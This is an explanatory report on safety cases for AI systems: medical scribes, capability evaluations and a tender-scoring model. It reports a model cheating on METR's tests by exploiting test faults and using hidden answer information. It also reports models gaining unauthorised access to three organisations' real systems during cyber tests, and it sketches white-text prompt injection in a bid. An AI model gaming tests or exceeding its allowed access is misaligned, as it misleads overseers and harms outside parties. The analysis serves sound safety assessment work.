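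Suppose a patient in an outpatient clinic mentions that penicillin once gave her a severe rash. The allergy is not in her record, and the tool leaves it out of the draft. Omissions are harder to spot than errors because there is no wrong word to notice. If the doctor misses this one, another doctor may prescribe her penicillin months later.

The two hazard logs could treat this as follows:

| | Supplier's entry | What the hospital adds |
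|---|---|---|
| Causes | Background noise, an unfamiliar accent, or a model that drops the detail when it summarises | A microphone beside the printer, patients who speak through interpreters, temporary doctors who have never used the tool |
| Controls | An allergy heading in every draft, with the full transcript beside it | A fixed place for the microphone, access to the tool only after training, review time in the clinic schedule |
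| Evidence | Test consultations with known allergies | Timed clinics, audits of notes, incident reports |
| Condition | A clinician checks every draft before saving it | The clinic manager protects 90 seconds per patient for the check |

The supplier's condition is incomplete as a guide to running a clinic. A doctor who sees 16 patients in a session needs 24 minutes to check the notes. Suppose the tool saves four minutes of typing per patient, or 64 minutes a session. If managers fill all 64 minutes with extra appointments, the doctor no longer has the 24 minutes of checking time that the safety argument depends on.

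Hospitals have a strong temptation to do this, because extra capacity is one reason to buy the tool. In a joint letter to hospital leaders in July 2026, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, NHS England and the MHRA said that these tools can help create capacity for more appointments. They also expect boards to make sure that users review and approve the output before anyone relies on it for patient care. A hospital can do both only if it subtracts the review time from the time saved before it books the extra appointments.

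An invented but plausible example shows how much the risk depends on the time doctors have to check drafts. Suppose the hospital holds 200,000 outpatient consultations a year, and patients mention an unrecorded allergy in one out of 20. If the tool omits 2% of these 10,000 allergies, 200 drafts a year will lack one. Doctors with enough time catch 90% of the omissions, so 20 get through, while doctors in a hurry catch 40%, so 120 get through. The supplier's tests would not reveal this difference, because the software is identical in both cases.

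The hospital therefore needs its own monitoring, and NHS England wants the hospital's data to be independent of the manufacturer's. A small random audit would rarely catch this hazard. If one draft in 1,000 omits an allergy, an auditor who checks 50 drafts a month would find an omission about once in 20 months. Searching the transcripts for words like "allergic" and checking 50 of the matching consultations each month would find about one a month.

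That search cannot find an allergy that the tool failed to transcribe. Signallers on the Cambrian Coast line had a similar problem because their screen depended on the faulty software. If the hospital keeps recordings, auditors could listen to a few of them. The hospital could also send patients a copy of the note and ask them to report anything missing. Many would not reply, but those who did could report omissions from memory, without relying on the audio or the transcript.

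The supplier's 2% figure also applies to only one version of the tool. NHS England and the MHRA expect contracts to give hospitals the right to monitor performance and manage changes, including the supplier's updates to the AI model. To use that right, the safety officer needs advance notice of each update and new test results to compare with the old ones.

### The dispute over medical device status

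On the day of the joint letter, the MHRA confirmed that a tool intended only to transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician's review is not a medical device. Its guidance gives five examples of products outside the device rules, and in all five a clinician reviews the output. A tool that suggests diagnoses is a device, and so is one that saves its own notes and orders tests without review.

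The Royal College of Physicians objected that these tools do more than transcribe, because they use generative AI to identify, interpret and prioritise information. It pointed out that suppliers previously had to register with the MHRA as makers of a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, to join the NHS's supplier list. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates also complained that the ruling leaves accuracy checks to doctors, who were not trained to assess such products.

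The MHRA's position follows from the legal definition, which depends on what the manufacturer intends the product to do. The MHRA also warns that a disclaimer does not exempt a product from the rules if the manufacturer advertises a medical purpose. But the critics are right about the safety argument, because a summary that omits an allergy can do the same harm whatever the manufacturer intended, and the main control is a tired person reading a plausible draft.

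Hospitals have had mixed advice on this point. The third version of NHS England's guidance says that summarisation by generative AI would probably make a product a medical device, and the joint letter refers hospitals to NHS England's guidance for further information. The same guidance makes clear that NHS safety requirements apply to digital products whether or not they are devices. A tool outside the device rules must therefore rely on the two DCB safety cases for most of its safety argument.

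### How well hospitals comply

In early 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, asking how many digital health technologies each used and whether these had assurance under the two standards. Usable data came from 178 organisations and covered 14,747 deployments. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that more than 10,000 of these deployments, about 70%, had no documented safety assurance. In the median organisation, about a quarter of the technologies had full assurance.

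Missing documents do not prove that a product is dangerous, because some organisations may have done the work and lost the file. The 61 that supplied no data could be better or worse than the rest. But a hospital without a hazard log has no record of who agreed to protect the review time. Ben Jeeves, who chairs a council of clinical safety officers, told Digital Health that the findings were alarming but not surprising.

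Oskrochi and colleagues note that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance. A shortage of staff is another likely reason for noncompliance. Patient Safety Learning's *Digital health technology compliance with clinical safety standards* (2025) says the findings raise concerns about organisations' capacity to assess and reduce the risks. Hospital trusts and other NHS providers in the study used 107 technologies on average. If a safety case takes ten working days to write, 107 of them would take one officer 1,070 days, or nearly five years. If each then needs two days of maintenance a year, maintaining them all would be a full-time job.

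NHS England can reply that the standards have already produced thousands of trained safety officers across suppliers and care organisations. It is preparing templates for hazard logs and safety cases, and it tells organisations without the skills to ask for help from their integrated care board, the body that plans health services for their area. The boards may not be able to help much. Those in the study used only about eight technologies each, so many will have little experience of writing safety cases.

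The focus groups supported a tiered approach, with stricter requirements for riskier products. This would help more than templates. If 20 of a hospital's 107 technologies could seriously harm a patient, full safety cases for those 20 would take 200 days, which one officer could finish within a year. The saving depends on sorting the products correctly, and a note-taking tool could easily be put in the wrong tier because it looks like office software.

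Central assessment could remove more of the work, because every hospital that buys the same tool needs the same evidence about how often it omits an allergy. One national team could examine that evidence for all of them. Note-taking suppliers on NHS England's list currently self-certify, and NHS England staff make only preliminary checks that the documents are complete. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* reports that a 2026 follow-up study recommended balancing central assessment with local risk management, because some risks depend on how each organisation uses a technology. For example, a national team could establish the 2% omission rate, but it could not tell whether a particular clinic had kept its 90 seconds per patient.

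The follow-up study left out primary care and adult social care. General practices are also adopting note-taking tools, and it is unknown how many of them have a safety case.

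## AI capability tests: how the test software changes the result

A developer can argue that an AI model is safe because it could not do the dangerous task in tests. This is an inability argument, the simplest kind of AI safety argument because it does not rely on filters, monitoring staff or the model's good behaviour. Buhl and colleagues expected early AI safety cases to use it, and later ones to need a different argument once models have the dangerous abilities.

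A test shows only what the model did with the tools, memory, computing budget and scoring rule it had at the time. The test harness, the software around the model during a test, supplies all four. A claim that a model "cannot" do something therefore depends on the harness used to test it.

### From a score to a claim about risk

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an inability argument for cyberattacks. Its top claim is that deploying the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Under that claim, the developer lists specific ways the model could add to the risk. For example, it might help a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could.

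Nobody can safely test a model's hacking ability on a real power station, so testers use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a hidden string in a practice system. The lowest-level claim in the safety argument is about a score, such as the claim that the model scored no higher than an apprentice.

Each step from the top claim to the score needs its own support. Someone has to show that the exercises resemble real attacks, that the pass mark matches an apprentice's skill, and that the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until further effort gains little. They also want an independent reviewer to see the records.

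In one published argument of this type, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step beyond earlier models, partly because of how long a software task it could complete. METR also relied on there being no "risk-critical" change in the model's architecture, training incentives or affordances (what it can access and do).

In an inability argument, a test that understates what a model can do is more dangerous than one that overstates it, because the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs. Overstating it leads the developer to pay for unnecessary safeguards or delay a harmless product.

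A railway supplier can pass a condition to the maintenance team, but an AI developer cannot require attackers to use the same harness as the testers. While the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can enforce some limits, such as a cap on each account's computing budget. It loses that control once it publishes the model for anyone to download, so its tests have to cover the best harness an attacker could plausibly build.

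### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. In September 2026 the foundation behind the test reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

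These are the best scores with each harness, at different settings for "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at every setting. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less each time.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
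| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The main difference between the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter is what information the model retains. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses a long record in a step called compaction.

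OpenAI had studied the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

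OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize published the September results itself, and they support the same conclusion. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort, so more reasoning did not make up for the missing memory.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. A risk assessor who saw only the 62.7% figure would conclude that Astra learns unfamiliar tasks much less efficiently than people do. That error would make the model look safer than it is, because OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in its own products.

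Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from a different one. On the Standard harness, Astra's gain was 55 percentage points, not 92. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but a risk assessor needs the one closer to deployment.

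### Scores that rise with the budget

Testers also limit the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) that a model may use on a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, raised these limits well above the usual level. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate.

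AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The token limit doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so if every doubling added the same amount, each would add about 5.4 percentage points. If a safety case allowed a success rate of up to 20%, the model would stay below that threshold at 10 million tokens, with about 17.5%, and cross it at about 14 million. An attacker could easily afford the extra tokens, since an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average.

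Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts them off first. This lowers a model's measured time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, at an 80% success rate, the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. In one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on its capability.

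Extra inference compute does not always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more compute than usual on several public tests. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, which contains hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions. They rose by only about 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, and HealthBench, a medical one. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

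The models could also submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and one correct answer was enough. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 percentage points when the harness reported whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it did not. The relevant figure depends on the use. An attacker usually finds out whether a break-in has worked, but a patient who asks a chatbot which tablets to skip cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a score based on the best of many answers would overstate how useful the chatbot is to the patient.

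### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate. The model often exploited faults in the test or used forbidden shortcuts, for example by getting at hidden information about the expected answer. METR calls this cheating, and detected it more often in Sol than in any other public model that it had tested with the same harness. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

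| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the test's reliable range |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the testers discard those five tasks. The first rule puts the 50% horizon below 16 hours and the other two put it above. Discarding leaves only five tasks, though it may seem the fairest choice. In METR's case, it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

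METR considers none of its three figures robust. An assessor who saw only "11.3 hours" might conclude that Sol would usually fail at a week's work, though it might have solved some of those tasks if it had not cheated. That error would lead the assessor to underestimate the model's risk. Someone who saw only "over 270 hours" would credit Sol with months of software work that it had not done.

The right scoring rule also depends on the risk. In a risk argument about cyberattacks, if a model exploits a fault in the test, that is evidence of a relevant skill, and scoring it only as a failure would hide that evidence.

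METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies on OpenAI's evidence instead of the independent measurement METR had set out to make. METR also suspects that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so another harness might have produced a different cheating rate.

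### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects. The model gets a description of a fault and changes the code, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI examined 138 of the problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 82 of the problems reviewed (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. Another 26 had tests for features that nobody had asked for. The remaining seven had other flaws.

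The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, so it is weak evidence about the other 362. But the 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the whole set. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. An assessor who did not know about the flaws would conclude that the best model still failed at about a fifth of ordinary programming repairs. Flawed tests could account for most of those failures, so the error again makes the model look less capable, and safer, than it is.

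OpenAI also found an error in the other direction. All the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the problems or their solutions, which suggests they had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning included details from the software's release notes. A high score could come partly from memory. Since the two errors affect different problems, an assessor cannot assume that they cancel out.

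OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too, and warns that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if only about 70% are sound, they must have passed some broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

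Broken tasks may also help explain why a larger token budget barely raised SWE-Bench Pro scores in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, since extra tokens don't help when a test rejects correct answers. An avionics supplier would have to qualify a checking tool before relying on its results in this way.

### When the test is not isolated

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had started reviewing its past tests after OpenAI reported an incident of its own that month.

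The test systems were supposed to have no internet connection, and the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), a misunderstanding with Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, left the systems connected. Two of the three affected organisations did not know about the activity until Anthropic contacted them.

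Isolating the test from the internet was meant to protect outsiders, but it also affected the results by limiting the tools the model could use. A model with an internet connection might find help online and score too high, or waste its budget on the wrong system and score too low. An assessor who believed the test was isolated would not know in which direction the score was wrong.

Testers need an independent check that a system is isolated, because a statement in the prompt is not evidence that it is. The green flags on the Cambrian signallers' screen were likewise not evidence that the speed restrictions had loaded. Before each run, for instance, testers could try to reach an outside address from within the test system, and a separate device could record any traffic that leaves it.

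They also have to look at the records. The earliest cases dated from April, but Anthropic found them only after it began a review on 23 July that covered 141,006 test sessions. By the next day, it had identified all three incidents and suspended its cyber tests.

### What a test report should record

A test report can state its conditions in six entries. The details below are for an invented cyber test:

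| Entry | Example | When to reassess the result |
|---|---|---|
| Harness version | Version 3.2, which keeps the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long records | The harness changes what it keeps |
| Budget | Scores at 2.5, 10 and 50 million tokens, with five attempts per task; still rising at 50 million | Larger budgets become affordable |
| Tools | A command line and Python; no internet, confirmed by a connection check before each run | The developer adds a web browser to the product |
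| Scoring rule | One correct answer in 20 submissions is enough, with no feedback; scores with cheating counted both as failure and as success | Testers find a better way to detect cheating |
| Known faults | Four of 70 tasks reject some correct answers; scores with and without them | Someone reports another faulty task |
| Gap from deployment | Customers can connect their own tools and run many copies at once; the test used one copy | A customer's setup goes beyond what the testers allowed for |

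Reporting the token limit used in a test takes very little work. AISI states its limit of 2.5 million tokens in the caption of a chart of cyber time horizons, so readers can see that a larger budget might give longer time horizons. Measuring scores at several budgets takes more work, but without those scores an assessor cannot tell whether the model has reached the limit of its ability or run out of tokens.

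The gap from deployment is the hardest entry to fill in, because the supplier often does not know which tools its customers will connect. The supplier can ask them to report major additions and leave a margin for better harnesses, as Buhl and colleagues do in their sketch of a safety case. The margin may have to be large. For Astra on ARC-AGI-3, it would have needed to cover 37 percentage points.

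## An AI system for evaluating government tenders

A government office that buys an AI tool usually has to ask whether the tool does a job at least as well as the person it replaces, and seldom whether it could help someone attack a power station. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build a safety case around the first question for a pilot system that scores tenders, the bids that companies submit for public contracts. Most of the researchers work at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, and one works at the University of Ottawa.

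### One human reviewer and one model

Traditionally, two people read each bid independently and score it for compliance, value for money and risk. If their scores differ, they discuss the bid or bring in a third person. The pilot replaces one of these reviewers with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model receives the bid and the scoring criteria in its prompt and returns an assessment with reasons. The developers chose not to train it on past decisions, because a model that had learned from old scores would agree with human reviewers partly by copying them.

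Bids have no officially correct scores, so nobody can measure the model's error rate directly. The top claim is therefore a comparison: the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. Lee and colleagues call this a marginal safety claim and define the marginal risk as:

marginal risk = risk with one human and the AI − risk with two humans

"Risk" here has nine dimensions, including fairness, security, privacy and cost. A negative number favours the AI.

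Their general pattern for such cases has three sub-claims:

- The AI system's judgements are at least as consistent as those of the process it replaces, for example when someone rephrases the prompt.
- It does the tasks that matter for safety within accepted limits.
- It causes no more harm than the old process when people or other AI systems try to make it fail, and it recovers at least as well.

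The developer then has to combine the results, show that any added risk stays within a margin set in advance, and justify the choice of comparison.

For the tender system, pairs of reviewers scored 200 synthetic bids. Pairs of humans were inconsistent in 3.0% of reviews on average, and pairs of a human and the AI in 2.8%, which gives a marginal risk of −0.2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues report that 2.8% is below an acceptance threshold of 5%, with 95% confidence. They conclude that the office can safely adopt the system and recommend continuing to monitor agreement and fairness.

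### What the 200 bids leave unproven

That conclusion goes well beyond the published evidence:

| Part of the case | Published evidence | Still unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 2.8% against 3.0% | Whether the reviewers agree on the right scores |
| Fairness | Measured, but without a published figure | Whether some kinds of bidder lose out |
| Resistance to manipulation | No published result | Whether a bidder can trick the model |
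| Choice of comparison | Procurement policy already accepts two human reviewers | How often two humans choose the wrong bid |

Even the consistency figure is weak evidence. Of 200 bids, 3.0% is six, but 2.8% is 5.6, so the rate presumably averages several scores per bid. If each bid counted once and the two sets of reviews were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 3.5 points better with the AI to 3.1 points worse, so the true rate with the AI could be double the human rate.

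The 5% threshold is also ambiguous. In the general pattern, the margin applies to the difference between the two processes, which would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8%. The case study instead compares the threshold with the AI pair's own rate of 2.8%. On the same simple assumptions, that rate has a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 6.1%, which extends above the threshold. Several scores per bid could narrow the interval, but the published figures do not show by how much.

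The main weakness is that two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, and a larger test would not fix this. Suppose each reviewer, working independently, misses 10% of the bids that break a mandatory rule. Both miss 1% of these bids, and they disagree about 18%. Now suppose the human reads the AI's assessment first and always accepts it. The pair then misses 10% of these bids, ten times as many as before, but measured consistency is perfect because they never disagree.

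This could easily happen, because Lee and colleagues describe the system as helping the remaining reviewer with assessments and justifications. The tender system therefore needs a condition that reviewers record their own scores before seeing the AI's. The software could enforce this by hiding the AI's assessment until then.

The synthetic bids also were not written by anyone with money at stake. A real bidder could add a line of white text to a document, telling the model to award full marks, and a human reviewer would not see it.

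### Claims with limits built in

Lee and colleagues use the term "constraint-based" for claims about systems that are safe only within stated limits. In their simplest example, a system is safe when it handles only text, the text comes from internal sources, and authorised employees use it. All three conditions are operating limits in the sense used in other industries. Lee and colleagues ask for evidence that someone or something enforces them.

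The tender system could not use this claim as it stands, because its input comes from outside companies that each want to influence the result. The office would need a different limit, such as accepting only plain text from which a program has removed hidden characters and formatting, and a test to show that the program works.

In another example, the claim is that a system is safe if it operates inside a "validated failure envelope" and, when it detects that it has left, moves to a safe state, such as halting, doing less, or handing the work to a human. This claim depends on the system detecting when it has left the envelope and on someone being available to take over.

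Suppose the office receives 1,000 bids a year, and 40 contain material that the tests did not cover, such as scanned drawings. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 960. A second human must review 84 bids (36 correctly flagged and 48 false alarms), and four unsuitable bids still go through unnoticed. The availability of second reviewers is therefore a resource condition, because the system has no safe state to fall back on if the office moves them all to other work to save money.

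A fallback can also be partial. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a care-home robot that a language model directs to visit three residents' rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that visit and allows the others. A corridor is badly lit but still within the approved conditions, so the robot may use it at limited speed. The tender office could likewise let the AI score the written parts of a bid and leave the drawings to a person.

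### When the supplier changes the model

This evidence describes one version of the model, and the office may not control which version it gets. This is the most practical part of the objection that older safety cases do not transfer to AI. According to Lee and colleagues, engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power work from precise specifications, identify hazards systematically and can treat the safety argument as largely settled until the next design change. Developers of AI models, however, discover many abilities and failures only after training. A supplier may also update the model without notice, and a new prompt or tool can change its behaviour.

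The contrast is somewhat exaggerated. The French version of GEST changed after the Cambrian team had borrowed its safety argument, and nobody knew about the 787's counter fault when the FAA approved the aircraft. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that older safety cases already deal with uncertainty, human operators and gradual change. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, from the older literature, quotes a standard that requires engineers to check amendments against the assumptions in the safety case. The paper adds that such standards give little advice on how to do this, although one change can lead to others in the requirements, arguments and evidence.

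The main difference is who decides when a change reaches the user. An avionics supplier can wait to install a compiler update until someone has assessed it, but an office that uses a model over the internet may find that the provider has already replaced it. Some providers let customers choose a dated version, but they eventually withdraw old versions.

Lee and colleagues propose a pattern for re-assessing the system after each update. The top claim becomes that the system remains acceptably safe after that update. Supporting this claim requires a verified procedure for changes, no statistically significant loss of safety compared with the previous version, live indicators within preset limits, and a record of who approved the new case. Researchers have also automated part of this work. The literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a link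 between software release pipelines and certification that lets monitoring data trigger a new safety evaluation.

The statistical condition is too easy to pass. If an update doubled the true rate of inconsistency from 3% to 6%, a comparison on 200 bids per version would find a significant difference only about 30% of the time. The office would need about 750 bids per version to raise that to 80%. The office should also set a limit on the acceptable loss, as the pattern for marginal risk does, because "no significant loss" can mean that the test was too small.

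Comparing each version only with the one before it could also let small increases in inconsistency accumulate. If the margin were five percentage points and each update added one point, every update could pass, but after five updates the rate would have risen from 3% to 8%. Comparing each version with the original human pairs would prevent this.

The office does not have to repeat the human scoring for every retest. If a person takes three hours to score a bid, having two people score each of 750 bids takes 4,500 hours, but the office can keep those scores and compare each new version's results with them. It would still need the provider to announce updates, or a small daily test that might reveal unannounced ones, and a person to cover the AI's share of the work during the retest.

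Bensalem and colleagues calculate what such a retest has to replace. Their robot has three layers of checks: whether its plan follows instructions and policy, whether its surroundings are within the approved conditions, and whether its movements stay safe. If these hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then:

P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each probability is 99%, the robot is safe in at least 97% of runs. If a new model lowers the first probability to 95%, the guarantee drops to 93%. The structure of the argument stays the same, but someone has to re-estimate the probabilities from new runs. This is difficult when the system is an AI agent because each step depends on earlier ones, so the usual statistics for independent trials do not directly apply.

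### Dynamic safety cases and live measures

A dynamic safety case links claims to measurements from the system in use, so that engineers can update the argument as conditions change. The idea came from traditional safety engineering. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, which Ibrahim Habli co-wrote, presented it with an aviation example years before the tender study. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a presentation of work at NASA, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) explain that it departed from the traditional view, under which engineers should not have to update the argument often, and a need to change it after the system enters service suggests that it was invalid from the start.

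Safety cases usually link a claim to live data through a safety performance indicator, a concept from the autonomous-vehicle standard UL 4600. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) defines it as a measure with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measure crosses the threshold, the claim is false. Some indicators give early warning, for example by tracking faults in a vehicle's perception, and others count harm that has already occurred.

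For the tender office, the claim could be that reviewers disagree on no more than 5% of bids. Suppose they score 20 bids a month, so two disagreements cross the threshold and trigger an alarm. At the normal rate of 3%, chance alone would trigger it in about 12% of months. If the true rate doubled to 6%, the alarm would sound in only about a third of months. Pooling a year of data would give a steadier figure, but the office might use a worse model for months before noticing.

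An indicator that has not raised an alarm is also weaker evidence than one that has. The same paper notes that, without a numerical model of confidence, good performance supports a claim only indirectly, through periodic expert reviews. *CUBICS* (2026), which concerns machine-learning components in safety-related systems, makes a similar criticism of runtime monitors. They typically report whether the system has broken a limit but not how likely it is to fail, and they may not reliably establish whether the system is in the conditions to which the limit applies.

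Another flaw in the disagreement rate is that it falls when human reviewers start to copy the AI. The office would do better to have another person score a few bids each month without seeing the earlier scores. It could also count how often reviewers change a score after reading the AI's, and how many losing bidders successfully challenge a decision.

Few AI safety cases have reached this stage. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that at most a tenth linked claims to monitoring and management action. They also warn that real-time data could overwhelm the people who maintain a case, and that the tools and standards for automatic updates do not yet exist.

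Re-assessment and live measures handle model updates well if the office learns of each update and can work without the AI while retesting it. They help less with unforeseen failures, because someone has to think of an indicator before software can measure it.

### The complaint from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that safety cases for frontier AI leave out methods that would still work. They argue that these cases concentrate on whether a finished model behaves dangerously in tests. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and bird-strike tests are only part of the evidence. An AI developer should similarly explain its choices of training data and methods, and continue the safety argument until it retires the model.

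Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. Clymer and co-authors define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much damage, and who decides.

Some of their criticisms are less convincing. For example, they object that the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues supports one claim with evidence, without an argument in between. Adelard's description of the notation allows this when the step is obvious, so the objection depends on whether the step was obvious in that case.

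Their own proposals start with a list of hazards. The developer should remove each hazard if possible, and otherwise make it less likely or less severe. A hazard log records the work, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept what remains. The proposals also include industry standards for the capability and safety levels that AI companies now set for themselves.

Feakins and colleagues sketch this for a model that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its knowledge comes partly from training data, which is too large for developers to clean completely. They therefore train the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, then train it to reason about safety rules before answering. Some risk remains, and human feedback can also make a model flatter its users, so the risk owner has to decide whether to accept both. Their diagram, in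 Goal Structuring Notation, shows separate evidence for each hazardous event from development, deployment and the period after release.

The hardest step is deciding when to stop reducing a risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop when the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. They also note that an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinitely severe. If so, no finite cost could be grossly disproportionate, and the principle would give no stopping point. Someone would then have to put a finite value on the harm or set a maximum probability by other means.

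Their method is easier to apply to the tender system. Before running any tests, the office could list as risks hidden instructions, bids too long for the model to process, and a possible bias toward bids written with AI. Each risk would need a control and an owner. Lee and colleagues expect developers to import risk assessments into their safety cases, but the published tender case doesn't include such a list. A list would have made it obvious that tests for manipulation were missing.

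The two groups disagree less than their criticisms suggest. Lee and colleagues say that nobody can list every AI hazard before a system is in use. Feakins and colleagues treat hazard identification as continuing throughout a system's life, so their approach does not need a complete list at the start. The tender office can begin with the hazards it can foresee and add others as tests and complaints reveal them.

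### What the EU AI Act makes suppliers and deployers do

The EU AI Act regulates some application conditions for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act's original list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants but not scoring tenders. An employer that replaces one of two CV reviewers with a model would have many of the same problems as the tender office.

Article 13 requires the supplier, which the Act calls the provider, to pass on instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page and the fuller wording from the law firm Mishcon de Reya include these items:

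| Information from the supplier | Kind of condition | Possible instruction for a CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications for input data, where appropriate | Operating limit | Use only text CVs in the four tested languages |
| Human oversight measures | Resource condition | A recruiter scores each CV before seeing the AI's score |
| Computing and hardware needed | Resource condition | Keep enough server capacity to run the input filter on every CV |
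| Maintenance and its frequency, including software updates | Tool condition | Rerun the stored test CVs after every update |
| Changes planned at the first official assessment | Tool condition | Accept new model versions only within the limits assessed |

The supplier must also state the system's expected lifetime and, where relevant, explain how to collect, store and interpret its logs.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deploying organisation must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. The people who oversee the system must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

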